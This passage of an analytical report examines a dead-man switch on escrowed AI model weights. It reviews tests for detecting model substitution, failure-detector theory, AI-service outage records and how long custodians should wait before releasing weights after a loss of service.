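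Early tests had serious weaknesses. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely and is cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name was also unreliable, because a hidden instruction could usually make it give a different one.

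Miao and colleagues' test relies on models being bad at choosing at random. Each model has favourites when asked to pick a number, a letter or a colour. The test asks the service five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored record of 1,000 answers per question from a trusted copy. On average, it detected all 240 possible complete replacements of one model by another among 16 models, including replacements from the same family. For the four models that the researchers studied in more detail, more than 99.5 per cent of decisions were correct. But only one in sixteen of those trials involved an honest service, so this figure is a poor measure of the false-alarm rate, which the test is designed to hold at about 5 per cent.

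If the supplier uses a substitute model for only some answers, the same method can estimate the share of answers affected. In simulations with an even mix of two models, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points after 250 requests and by 3 after 1,000. This could be useful if a contract let the supplier use a named fallback model at busy times, but only for a certain share of requests.

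Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) use 200 ordinary requests in *API-TAIL* to test whether a provider occasionally substitutes another model for the one it promised. They run the promised model on their own machine and measure how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make the whole batch more or less likely, so the method adjusts for that shift before counting the answers that remain very unlikely. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the answers, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type.

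The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In three set-ups, the detection rate was between 33 and 69 per cent. In a fourth, with longer answers and the provider's default settings, it never exceeded 7 per cent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. This test might therefore miss a supplier that quietly moved some of a country's traffic to the previous release.

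Chauvin and colleagues built a cheaper test that detects any change in a model. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. A tiny change in the weights can make one of those words disappear from the answers. The test sends five such prompts three times each. On small models that the researchers had deliberately altered, it gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90 per cent of the time. They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A contract that treated every change as a breach would have put those eight services, 15 per cent of the total, in dispute.

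| Test | Requests | Comparison needed | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Stored answers from a trusted copy | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models, with full substitution | About 5% by design, far more if settings change |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | The model's weights | At least 69% detection in 13 of 16 cases, with 10% substitution | At most 6.9% across 26 honest services |
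| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | The same service's earlier answers | Ranks changed above unchanged about 90% of the time | Depends on the chosen threshold |

All three tests are cheap. An audit using Miao and colleagues' method costs less than five cents, and one using Mei and colleagues' method costs under 16 cents and takes a few minutes of computing. Finding a trustworthy comparison is harder. A customer who suspects a reseller can compare its service with the developer's own, but with a dead-man switch on model weights, the developer is the party under suspicion.

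The deposit provides a way to avoid this problem. While testing the weights before encryption, the auditor could also ask the deposited copy each of Miao and colleagues' five questions a thousand times and keep the answers to compare with the live service's. Mei and colleagues' method suits secret weights less well, because the tester would need an unencrypted copy for every audit. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs no copy, but it would not detect the wrong model if the supplier had served it from the first day.

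### Verifiable inference

A supplier that cooperates can offer stronger evidence. One approach, verifiable inference, lets a customer check that a particular model produced a particular answer. Rerunning the request and looking for an identical answer is not enough. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services, with the models set to choose the likeliest word each time, and the answers never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines. Chauvin and colleagues describe a method, Token-DiFR, that compares the output with that of a trusted copy of the model using the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would remove the need for a trusted copy, but Cai and colleagues note that they still require a great deal of computation for large models.

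Cai and colleagues consider sealed hardware the most robust option. Part of the chip runs software that the machine's operator cannot alter, and the chip signs a statement of what it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using sealed hardware reduced total output by about 3 per cent and increased the wait for the first word by 16 per cent. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip, so the slowdown could be different for a frontier model spread over many chips.

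The recipient then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) describes such a component as a third party by proxy, because it does what that party wants inside somebody else's device. A recipient worried about the US government may not be reassured by a signature from an American chip. The signature also shows only which model produced an answer, so a supplier could run the right model in sealed hardware and never send the recipient its answers.

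### What the tests miss

All of these tests are weakened if the supplier can recognise them, as it may. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Asking for a random colour fifty times is easy to spot, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) aims for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But disguise can make a test less sensitive. When Mei and colleagues adapted that test to allow for honest differences in settings, it caught none of the cases with 10 per cent substitution at 200 requests. Even ordinary questions can reveal the tester if they come from an account used only for testing.

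Probes can also miss a cutoff that affects only some users. Suppose a supplier cuts off 1 per cent of the recipient's accounts, among them the defence ministry's. Even if a tester could send 200 probes from randomly chosen accounts, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none came from a blocked account. A tester with five accounts of its own would almost certainly miss the block.

A positive result also does not show what changed or whether the change did any harm. Miao and colleagues say their test cannot distinguish a substituted model from the right one with an added search tool or a hidden instruction. When they made supposedly minor changes to the settings, such as adding a neutral instruction, their test wrongly flagged Claude in up to 31 per cent of audits and some other models more often. Mei and colleagues' test flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions in 79 per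 cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones.

### Which evidence should stop the timer

These error rates make the substitution tests unsuitable for controlling the release timer. A daily test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest supplier about 18 times a year. Thirty false alarms in a row would almost never happen by chance, but a harmless new instruction could make the test fail every day until somebody recorded a new reference.

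The daily heartbeat should test only whether requests from the recipient's accounts get answers and whether those answers solve a few problems well below the model's full ability. The problems would stop a supplier from passing with a canned reply. The custodians could accept either a receipt signed by the recipient or a successful set of probes from inside the country. The recipient then could not start the countdown by refusing to sign while the probes succeeded, and broken test equipment would not start it while the recipient kept signing. If the custodians required both, either failure alone would start the countdown.

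This rule does not protect the recipient from a supplier that keeps a mediocre service running. Substitution, throttling and unfair prices would not stop the heartbeat. The recipient would have to take its test results to an arbitrator or panel and wait for a decision while the weights stayed locked.

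## Can silence from a failure be told apart from silence from a cutoff?

The custodians cannot tell from silence alone why the heartbeats stopped. Computer scientists have worked since the 1980s on a simpler version of this problem, which is how one machine can tell that another has crashed.

### Slow machines and dead machines

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that a group of machines is not guaranteed to reach a joint decision if even one of them might crash without warning. The proof assumes that machines can run at any speed, that messages can take any length of time to arrive, and that there are no synchronised clocks. Under these conditions, a machine waiting for a reply cannot tell whether the other machine has died or is only running slowly.

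Suppose the nine custodians had to exchange messages to agree on whether to release the weights. In some cases the outcome would depend on which messages arrived first. Fischer and colleagues show that from any such undecided position, the next message can arrive at a moment that leaves the group undecided. If this keeps happening, the group never decides, even though every message eventually arrives. The custodians could not safely go ahead without a silent colleague either, because that colleague might be slow and about to act on a different decision.

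Borrill (2026) points out in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* that the theorem is easy to overstate. The proof assumes, rather than proves, that slow and dead machines look alike, and it doesn't apply to a network with a known limit on delays. Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems may still be solvable in practice under realistic assumptions about timing.

Each of the switch's custodians runs its own timer, so they do not have to agree on anything. But the thirty-day deadline assumes that a supplier still providing service will get at least one valid heartbeat through in that time. If a wrecked signing system takes five weeks to replace, that assumption is false, and the custodians cannot tell this from the silence alone.

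### Completeness and accuracy

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), accept that failure detectors make mistakes and ask how good one has to be to remain useful. Their detector is a program that keeps a list of machines suspected of having crashed. Completeness requires that every crashed machine eventually goes on the list and stays there. Accuracy limits how machines can be wrongly listed, and in its strictest form no machine goes on the list before it crashes. In a switch on weights, failures of completeness are missed triggers and failures of accuracy are false ones.

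Each demand is easy to meet if the other is ignored. A detector that always suspects every machine is complete, but Chandra and Toueg call it useless because it gives no information. Likewise, custodians could rule out a missed cutoff by releasing the weights on the first day, or rule out a mistaken release by destroying their shares.

Strict accuracy is difficult, if not impossible, in many real systems, so Chandra and Toueg also define a weaker form in which false suspicions must eventually stop. A typical detector suspects a machine when its message is overdue. If the message then arrives, the detector stops suspecting the machine and waits longer for its later messages. After enough mistakes, the wait is usually long enough to prevent more of them.

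A switch cannot learn by lengthening its deadline after each false trigger, because the first one may hand over the weights. Even if someone halted every false trigger in time, this method would be unwise, since a supplier planning a cutoff could stage a few false alarms beforehand to lengthen the deadline. Chandra and Toueg's algorithms can tolerate an unreliable detector because suspicion alone never causes anything irreversible. If the detector keeps failing, the machines may never reach a decision, but they will not reach conflicting ones. A switch would have similar protection if a missed deadline opened an inquiry instead of releasing the key.

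When an earlier system called Isis wrongly suspected that a machine had failed, it forced the machine to crash, which made the suspicion true. A contract could do something similar by counting thirty days of silence as a cutoff, whatever the cause. Releasing the weights after that would not be a mistake in law, but a supplier whose signing machine had burned would still lose control of them.

Kozhaya and colleagues prove that when messages have to arrive by a fixed time over unreliable links, even a separate detector that identifies every faulty machine cannot guarantee delivery, because a working machine may be unreachable in time. The custodians could therefore know from other sources that the supplier was still operating and yet receive no heartbeat from it before the deadline.

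### Measuring a detector

"Eventually" is too vague for a contract. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, propose three measures that attach numbers to it:

| Measure | Definition | Meaning for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | From a crash to the start of permanent suspicion | How long a real cutoff lasts before the switch triggers |
| Mistake recurrence time | From the start of one wrongful suspicion to the start of the next | How often false triggers happen |
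| Mistake duration | From the start of a wrongful suspicion to its correction | How long a false trigger lasts before a heartbeat gets through |

With daily heartbeats and a thirty-day deadline, detection takes 29 to 30 days, depending on how soon after the last heartbeat the supplier cuts off service.

Accuracy needs two measures because detectors that match on one can differ widely on the other. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two detectors are each right 75 per cent of the time, but one makes four times as many mistakes as the other.

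For a switch, the duration of a mistake can matter more than its frequency. Suppose one detector raises a false alarm lasting one day every 100 days, and another raises one lasting thirty days every 3,000 days. Both are right 99 per cent of the time. If the custodians waited ten days after the trigger before publishing their shares, the first detector would cause three or four false alarms a year but no false release, while the second would cause a false release about once in eight years. But in the basic design, the custodians publish as soon as their timers run out, so the first detector would cause them to release the weights within months.

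### Suspicion on a scale

Most detectors give a yes-or-no answer. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replace it with a number, phi, that rises as the silence continues:

phi = −log₁₀(probability that a heartbeat would arrive later than now)

The detector uses the recent gaps between heartbeats, which it assumes follow a normal curve, to estimate the probability that a working machine's next heartbeat would arrive even later. That probability is about 10 per cent when phi is 1, 1 per cent when phi is 2, and 0.1 per cent when phi is 3.

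Suppose a supplier's heartbeats arrive 24 hours apart on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, and the last one came 26 hours ago. The silence is two standard deviations longer than the average gap. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 2.3 per cent of them are longer than that, so phi is −log₁₀(0.023), or about 1.6. After another hour of silence, phi is about 2.9.

A scale allows a staged response. In Hayashibara and colleagues' example, a computer that hands out jobs first stops sending new ones to a silent worker, then reassigns its unfinished jobs, and removes it only when phi is high. Custodians could similarly telephone the supplier at a low phi value and send out testers at a higher one.

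But high values of phi are unreliable, because the normal curve badly underestimates how likely long silences are. In the example above, a single lost message would produce a gap of 48 hours and a phi of about 127, which would put the chance of a working supplier being that late at one in 10¹²⁷.

A test by Hayashibara and colleagues shows the same problem. For a week in April 2004, a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan, nearly six million in all. The average gap between arrivals was 103.9 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 104.1. Only 0.4 per cent of messages were lost, but the losses came in bursts, and the longest lasted about two minutes. Neither machine had failed, yet that gap was more than a thousand standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve gives it a probability of practically zero. Because a switch is triggered only by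 long silences, it needs to be set using records of how long real interruptions last rather than a curve fitted to ordinary days.

The detector also adapts to its network. In Hazelcast's version, described in the software company's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, a slow or unreliable connection lengthens the silence needed to suspect a failure. This is sensible when all the machines belong to one owner, but in an access guarantee it would let a supplier extend its own deadline by sending heartbeats more and more irregularly.

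Even a perfectly calibrated phi would measure only how unlikely the silence would be if everything were working. The chance that a cutoff caused the silence also depends on how common cutoffs and long outages are.

### When observers disagree

A monitored machine can also get worse while its monitor reports that it is healthy, which engineers call gray failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of hidden faults in an AI agent system, credits the idea to Huang and colleagues, who found gray failure behind most cloud incidents. They traced it to differential observability, meaning that the application and the monitor detect different states of the same system.

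Borrill describes an example inside a single computer. If the link to a graphics chip cannot stabilise its signal at full speed, it can fall back to a speed 12.8 times slower without reporting an error. A monitor that checks only whether the link is up will not detect the slowdown.

*A model of actors and grey failures* (2022) lists faults that come and go, faults in only part of a system, and slowdowns. Any of these could affect an AI service while its heartbeat continued. The service might fail every afternoon but pass a test every morning, or it might answer requests from banks but not from hospitals. The recipient would then accurately report a loss of service while the custodians saw valid heartbeats.

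The reverse case, in which the heartbeat fails while the model keeps working, is more dangerous because it can release the weights, but it is also easy to check. In the design so far, the recipient's receipts and the testers' results reach the custodians inside the supplier's message, so if that message is lost, the custodians receive none of the evidence. The testers should therefore also be able to report to the custodians directly.

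Borrill proposes a network protocol that puts an incomplete transaction into an "in doubt" state until other evidence settles what happened, so ambiguous silence is not treated as conclusive. The paper reports no measurements of the protocol, but a dead-man switch could use the same idea without the protocol itself, by adding an "in doubt" state to "served" and "cut off".

### Why a cutoff is not a crash

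A failure detector is meant to establish whether a machine has stopped. The reason does not matter, because the remedy is always to move the work to another machine. Under an access guarantee, the reason for a loss of access is decisive, because the loss can be a cutoff only if somebody chose it.

Even proof that somebody chose to stop the service would not show that the cutoff was political. A 2023 review of internet disruptions by the network company Cloudflare mentions a large American university that disconnected itself from the internet after a cyberattack. A supplier might do the same to stop an intruder from stealing its models, and a guarantee against political cutoffs should not release the supplier's weights in that case.

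Timing can hint at whether a cutoff was deliberate. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) compared 219 government-ordered internet shutdowns with 714 accidental outages across 155 countries. The shutdowns were more likely to start exactly on the hour. More than 55 per cent of them lasted a multiple of 30 minutes, against 15 per cent of the outages, according to a summary of the study that Lantern wrote for developers of anti-censorship tools. Political events were an even better guide. A shutdown was 16 times as likely on the day of an election and 9 times as likely on the day of a protest, but accidental outages were no more likely on those days.

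These patterns are too weak to justify releasing weights. By the study's figures, nearly half of the disruptions that lasted a multiple of 30 minutes were still accidental, because accidents were much more common overall. An interruption's length is also known only once service returns, when nobody needs the weights any more. The patterns come from governments that repeatedly disconnect their own people, often for a few hours at a time. A supplier that ends a foreign country's access may do so only once, and could easily avoid a suspicious hour. Political timing is harder to avoid, so a silence that begins during a trade dispute deserves a closer look, though it could still be a coincidence.

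### Evidence of a choice

Better evidence comes from outside the heartbeat. The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the custodians can check each item themselves.

| Evidence | Points towards | Strength | Ease of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signed by the supplier | Cutoff | Very strong | Hard, needs the signing key |
| Official order | Cutoff | Very strong if the government confirms it | Hard once published, easy for a leaked copy |
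| Error code for a blocked region | Cutoff | Moderate | Easy for the recipient, harder if many testers see it |
| Loss in one country while others have service | Cutoff | Moderate | Easy for the recipient, which can block its own traffic |
| Failure of unrelated services at the same time | Outage | Strong if they share a cause | Hard to invent, but a supplier could wait for a real one |
| Repair work in progress | Outage | Weak as an announcement, strong if inspected | Easy to announce, costly to stage for weeks |

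A signed refusal would be a short statement, signed with the heartbeat key, saying that the supplier has stopped serving the recipient and why. It must include the reason because a supplier may also refuse service over unpaid bills. A contract could require the supplier to issue one within a day of any deliberate stop. An honest company might comply, but its government could forbid it to, so the absence of a refusal would not prove that the silence came from a failure.

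The June 2026 suspension left much clearer evidence than a missing signal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says when the company received the order (5:21 pm on 12 June) and whom it covered. Custodians would not have had to guess whether someone had decided to cut off access. A secret order would leave no such record, and a government that wanted to avoid triggering a switch would have a reason for secrecy.

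An error code may not show whether a cutoff was deliberate. A supplier could answer every request from one country with 451, the standard web code for material withheld for legal reasons, but a hospital elsewhere could get the same code if a database of internet addresses wrongly placed it in that country. The recipient would also have trouble proving what it received, because an ordinary secure connection lets the user verify who sent a reply but leaves no signature to show anyone else. Matching results from several independent testers would be more convincing than the recipient's screenshots.

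Comparing service across countries would not have revealed the cutoff in June. Because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, which from outside looks like a worldwide technical failure. Comparing countries can also make a technical failure look like a targeted cutoff, because a damaged undersea cable can cut service to one country and leave the rest unaffected. Comparing models would have been more useful in June, since Anthropic's other models stayed available.

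For accidents, the custodians could borrow two rules from Bischof and colleagues. Their project recorded an outage only if at least two independent kinds of measurement fell at the same time, or if an outside source confirmed a drop in one. Before recording it, they also checked unrelated parts of the world, and if the same drop appeared there, they assumed their own equipment was at fault. A custodian could do this by following a public signal unrelated to the supplier, such as the League of Entropy's signed numbers. If that signal also disappeared, the custodian should suspect its own connection first.

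Announcements of repairs deserve less trust. According to Cloudflare's review, several major internet providers acknowledged network problems without ever disclosing the cause. A company can easily promise a fix on its status page, whether or not one is coming. A burned data centre that an inspector can walk through is much better evidence of a failure, as is service that returns region by region.

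### Four patterns and what to do

No single item in the table is both strong and always available, so the custodians have to consider them in combination.

| What the custodians find | Likely explanation | What should happen to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No heartbeats, but testers and the recipient's users still get answers | Fault in the signing system or the messages | Stay locked while the supplier repairs the heartbeat |
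| Service lost, unrelated services down too, and inspectors can see repairs | Outage | Stay locked, with fresh checks at fixed intervals |
| Service lost, with a confirmed order or a signed refusal that names the recipient | Cutoff, if the guarantee covers the stated reason | Release process begins |
| Service lost while other countries or the supplier's other models still work, with no order and no visible fault | In doubt | Stay locked while the supplier explains and admits an inspector |

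The hardest case to identify is a supplier cutting off service without admitting it, because a faulty software update can look identical at first. The supplier holds most of the evidence that would distinguish the two, such as server logs and records of who changed which settings. The contract could therefore give the supplier a fixed time to produce these records and treat a refusal as evidence of a cutoff.

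That evidence would still be inconclusive. A supplier might refuse to hand over its logs because they contain other customers' secrets, or because a court has sealed them. It could also hand over forged logs, which an inspector would have to compare with the testers' own records. A person, not a timer, has to weigh these explanations.

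## How long should the silence last before anything is released?

The thirty-day deadline used so far was only an example. A deadline should be longer than almost any accidental interruption to the heartbeat, but short enough that the recipient can cope with a real cutoff until it expires.

### How long accidents last

Faults at AI companies usually last hours. One of the longest began at OpenAI on the night of 9 June 2025, when a routine system update disconnected many of the servers that run its models. OpenAI needed about fifteen hours to restore everything, partly because it had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers. Even at the worst point, about 65 per cent of ChatGPT requests and 75 per cent of requests from customers' own software succeeded. A daily check that sent ten requests from such software and needed one answer would then have had about a one-in-a-million chance of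 failing, assuming the failures were independent.

Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a March 2026 incident, open for nearly ten hours, in which a slow internal network disrupted two models. An OpenAI outage in April lasted about four hours, according to IsDown's *Users unable to load ChatGPT, Codex and API Platform* (2026). OpenAI (2026) traced a shorter failure on 2 June to a settings change. Another bad change caused two failures on 25 July because an automatic process reinstalled the faulty settings after engineers had removed them (OpenAI, 2026).

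The companies that AI services rely on have similar faults. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a failure of over fourteen hours at Amazon's cloud business. It began when two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and deleted the internet addresses of an important database. A month later, an oversized settings file crashed software across the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) called the outage its worst since 2019, though it lasted less than six hours.

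*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in language-model services at Microsoft. Engineers can often repair such faults within a day by undoing a change or moving work to healthy machines, but physical damage to a building or cable can take weeks to repair. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 took down more than 600 systems, some of which were still offline a month later. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable, and repairs took 38 days.

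| Event | Cause | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | System update | 15 h 24 min | ChatGPT and other services, no region named |
| AWS, October 2025 | Faulty automation | 14 h 32 min | Northern Virginia, with some effects elsewhere |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized settings file | 5 h 46 min | Worldwide |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Slow internal network | 9 h 47 min | Two models, no region named |
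| OpenAI, April 2026 | Not stated | About 4 h | ChatGPT and other services, no region named |
| OpenAI, 2 June 2026 | Change in settings | 2 h 15 min | Several services, no region named |
| OpenAI, 25 July 2026 | Change in settings | 51 min and 34 min | Several services, no region named |
| South Korean data centre, September 2025 | Fire | Days to over a month | Government systems nationwide |
| Tonga's cable, January 2022 | Volcanic eruption | 38 days | One country |
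| Sudan's internet shutdown, October 2021 | Government order after a coup | 24 days | One country |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | US export-control order | 19 days | Worldwide |

With daily heartbeats, none of the software faults in the table would have used more than about a day of the deadline. Tonga's cable break would have outlasted a thirty-day deadline. Testers there could have sent a short report by satellite, but to be accurate they would have had to report that most people could not reach the service.

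Sudan's shutdown is different because the country's own authorities ordered it. A guarantee has to exclude silences that the recipient's government causes, or a country could obtain the weights by switching off its own internet.

### Why status pages are a poor clock

An open incident on a company's status page does not always mean that service has stopped, so custodians who time a silence from these pages could start counting while the models are still running. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), a copy of the company's notices, includes a fault that stayed open for more than six days in October but affected only the pages that show customers their usage. The models kept answering. In November, email and calendar tools that link Claude to Microsoft's software failed for about 25 hours because of a fault at Microsoft, according to Anthropic (2026).

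Companies can also mark an incident resolved before service returns. Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes customers' requests on to AI models, opened an incident when Anthropic's Fable 5 disappeared in June. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident resolved two days later, although the model did not return until July.

The most serious omission is that overall uptime figures can leave out the suspension of a model. Anthropic (2026) gave 99.46 per cent uptime for the programming interface that customers' software uses over the 90 days to 26 August, which allows for less than twelve hours of downtime. Those 90 days included the whole suspension of the company's two best models, so the figure cannot have counted it as downtime. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) listed the suspension as a "minor" outage. Custodians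 who relied on these summaries might never have started a timer, so they need to run their own tests of the model that the guarantee covers.

### Why a short silence is probably an accident

Most short silences are accidents because accidents are much more common than cutoffs. This is the base-rate problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a recipient loses service by accident for more than an hour 20 times a year and is cut off once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Only 0.1 out of every 20.1 silences longer than an hour would then be a cutoff, so a switch that released the weights after an hour would be wrong about 99.5 per cent of the time.

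Waiting longer before release filters out most accidental outages. Suppose there are 20 accidental outages and 0.1 cutoffs a year, and that one outage in 2,000 lasts past 14 days, while every cutoff does. Then 0.01 outages and 0.1 cutoffs a year last that long, so cutoffs account for 0.1 out of 0.11 of these silences, or about 91 per cent.

That describes only what a trigger probably means once it has happened. The supplier also needs to know how likely a false trigger is over the life of the agreement. At 0.01 false triggers a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is about 18 per cent, and few governments would accept that risk of handing over a frontier model by accident.

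The results change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | 14-day silences that are cutoffs | Chance of a false trigger in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 91% | 18% |
| 50 outages a year instead of 20 | 80% | 39% |
| One outage in 200 lasts past 14 days | 50% | 86% |
| One cutoff in 100 years | 50% | 18% |

In the last row, false triggers are as frequent as before, but real cutoffs are rarer. A larger share of triggers would therefore be false for a switch between two friendly countries than for one between countries that often quarrel, even if both used the same equipment.

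### Which numbers are measured

The figure of 20 outages a year is a guess at how many would stop the service a guarantee covers. It has some support, but it may well be too high. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) gives details of the 25 most recent incidents up to 24 October, which cover 80 days. Eleven stayed open for more than an hour, a rate of about 50 a year. But many affected only some models or an added feature, and some notices stayed open after service had returned. On 29 September, for example, an incident was open for over two hours, although the fault lasted 59 minutes.

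The cutoff rate is a much weaker guess. The suspension of June 2026 is only one event, so it provides little evidence of how often such events will happen over the next 20 years. It is also the only evidence for assuming that every cutoff lasts more than 14 days.

The risk of a false trigger depends most on the share of outages that last longer than 14 days, which nobody has measured. An observer would need to see about 6,000 outages, none longer than 14 days, to be 95 per cent confident that the share is below one in 2,000. At 20 outages a year, that would take 300 years.

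The available records allow only a rough extrapolation. One of the eleven incidents at Claude.ai lasted more than seven hours. If the same fraction remained after each sevenfold increase in duration, one in 11 would last past 7 hours, one in 121 past 49 hours, and one in 1,331 past 343 hours, which is just over 14 days. This is close to the assumed one in 2,000, but the agreement is partly luck, because the same method would give one in 166 if two of the eleven had lasted more than seven hours.

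The pattern may also be wrong for long outages, since their causes differ. Very few software faults last two weeks, so the main risk comes from fires, broken cables, wars and attacks. How often these would silence a heartbeat depends on the supplier and recipient. A supplier with data centres on three continents could lose one and keep serving, but a small island with one cable could be cut off entirely, and a figure taken from Claude.ai's notices would badly underestimate the island's risk.

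### Several monitors and a shared fault

Custodians could reduce false reports by using three monitors and counting a silence only when at least two report it. Suppose each monitor wrongly reports silence 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent, which is more than thirty times better than one monitor alone.

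Suppose that a shared cause also makes all three wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. The total rises to about 0.13 per cent, more than three quarters of it from the shared cause. Adding two more monitors and requiring three reports out of five would cut the independent part to 0.001 per cent, but the total would still be just over 0.1 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why, once a few monitors must agree, it is more useful to find what they have in common than to add another.

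A dependency that monitors share can be hard to find. In the AWS failure, the database fault was in Northern Virginia, but some customers of Amazon's data-analysis service Redshift lost access in every region, because a defect made the service contact Northern Virginia to look up users. Monitors in Brazil, Japan and Germany could have a similar hidden dependency. On the day of Cloudflare's large outage, the Claude.ai website also failed for about three hours, and IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) records that Anthropic blamed an outside vendor without naming it.

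Two routes to a model may not be independent. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026) tested Fable 5 every five minutes, both directly and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to AI companies. If Anthropic's servers had failed, both routes might have failed.

Unrelated failures can also look related. While Cloudflare was investigating its outage, its status page, which did not run on Cloudflare's network, went down by coincidence. This persuaded some engineers that somebody was attacking the company. Custodians could make the same mistake if a political quarrel or a second fault coincided with a silence.

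In the AWS failure, an automatic system also acted on missed check-ins. AWS's management software checks each physical server every few minutes to renew a lease, much like a heartbeat. The checks needed the database that had become unreachable, so leases began to expire across the region. The servers were healthy and kept running customers' programs, but the software stopped assigning them new work.

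After engineers repaired the database, so many leases needed renewing that they expired again before the software could finish, and clearing the backlog took another three hours. Later that morning, a separate system began to remove healthy machines from service because its checks were failing. Engineers switched off the automatic removal and brought the machines back. AWS said it would limit how much capacity the system could remove in future. A custodian cannot take back a published key share, so a dead-man switch needs its limits in place before the first failure.

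### What the recipient loses by waiting

A longer deadline makes the recipient wait longer for help after a real cutoff. Nobody has measured what a country loses when a frontier model disappears for a month, so the entries below are judgements that assume the recipient has no substitute.

| User | After 1 day | After 14 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Staff write notes and letters themselves | Paperwork piles up and patients wait longer | The hospital needs more staff or a different system |
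| Government office | Replies are late | Decisions on permits and benefits miss legal deadlines | Staff have to redesign procedures that relied on the model |
| Cyber defenders | Investigations slow down, perhaps during an attack | Attackers may find weaknesses first | Unfixed weaknesses accumulate |

Hospitals and offices can return to older methods if they have kept them in working order. Their losses mostly grow with time, so the difference between 14 and 30 days matters. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the June suspension stopped some businesses mid-task, which suggests that many had no older method ready.

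Cyber defenders could suffer most on the first day. Woodward and Rogoyski report that security companies say AI has cut incident investigations from hours to minutes. Attackers can keep trying cheaply. In early 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company at about £65. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as outdated software. A country that has fixed these failings can go without its best model for longer.

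No reasonable deadline would help during that first day. A switch fast enough to help a hospital within 24 hours would also release the weights after an outage not much longer than OpenAI's in June 2025. The recipient therefore needs another way to get through the first days.

### Using a fallback model to buy time

In June, the software company Notion used a fallback model, a second model that takes over when the main one is unavailable. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that Notion went without Fable 5 for almost 19 days and switched its customers' automated assistants to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The incident was classed as minor.

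That fallback worked because the order covered only two models. An order against a whole country could remove everything the supplier sells. Buying the same model through another company would not help much. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reported that Amazon, which also sold access to Anthropic's models, withdrew both suspended models in all regions at Anthropic's request. Models from one supplier can also fail together. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported that on 23 June, during the suspension, an ordinary fault caused errors on several of Anthropic's other models.

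An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, gives better protection if the recipient runs it on its own machines, because neither the supplier nor the company that made the model can switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future models from its companies, but that would not disable a copy already downloaded. The fallback would gradually become outdated, which matters little over thirty days.

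The loss in quality depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government assessment that compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models in July 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of exploiting 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might not get these results. These tests measure attack, but defenders also need to find flaws before others do. They would probably notice the difference, though a clerk summarising letters might not.

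A fallback also gives the recipient a use for computers that would otherwise stand idle for years, since it has to own suitable machines before any release. The recipient could run the fallback on them every week for real work, which would keep its engineers in practice and reveal broken equipment. After a release, the same machines could load the released model.

Extending the deadline from 14 to 30 days adds 16 days of waiting to each cutoff, or 1.6 days a year if there is one cutoff every ten years. If the longer deadline reduces false triggers from 0.01 to 0.004 a year, roughly what the sevenfold pattern suggests, it prevents 0.006 a year. Assuming nobody would have halted those triggers, the extension is worthwhile when one false release does more harm than about 270 days without the model (1.6 ÷ 0.006).

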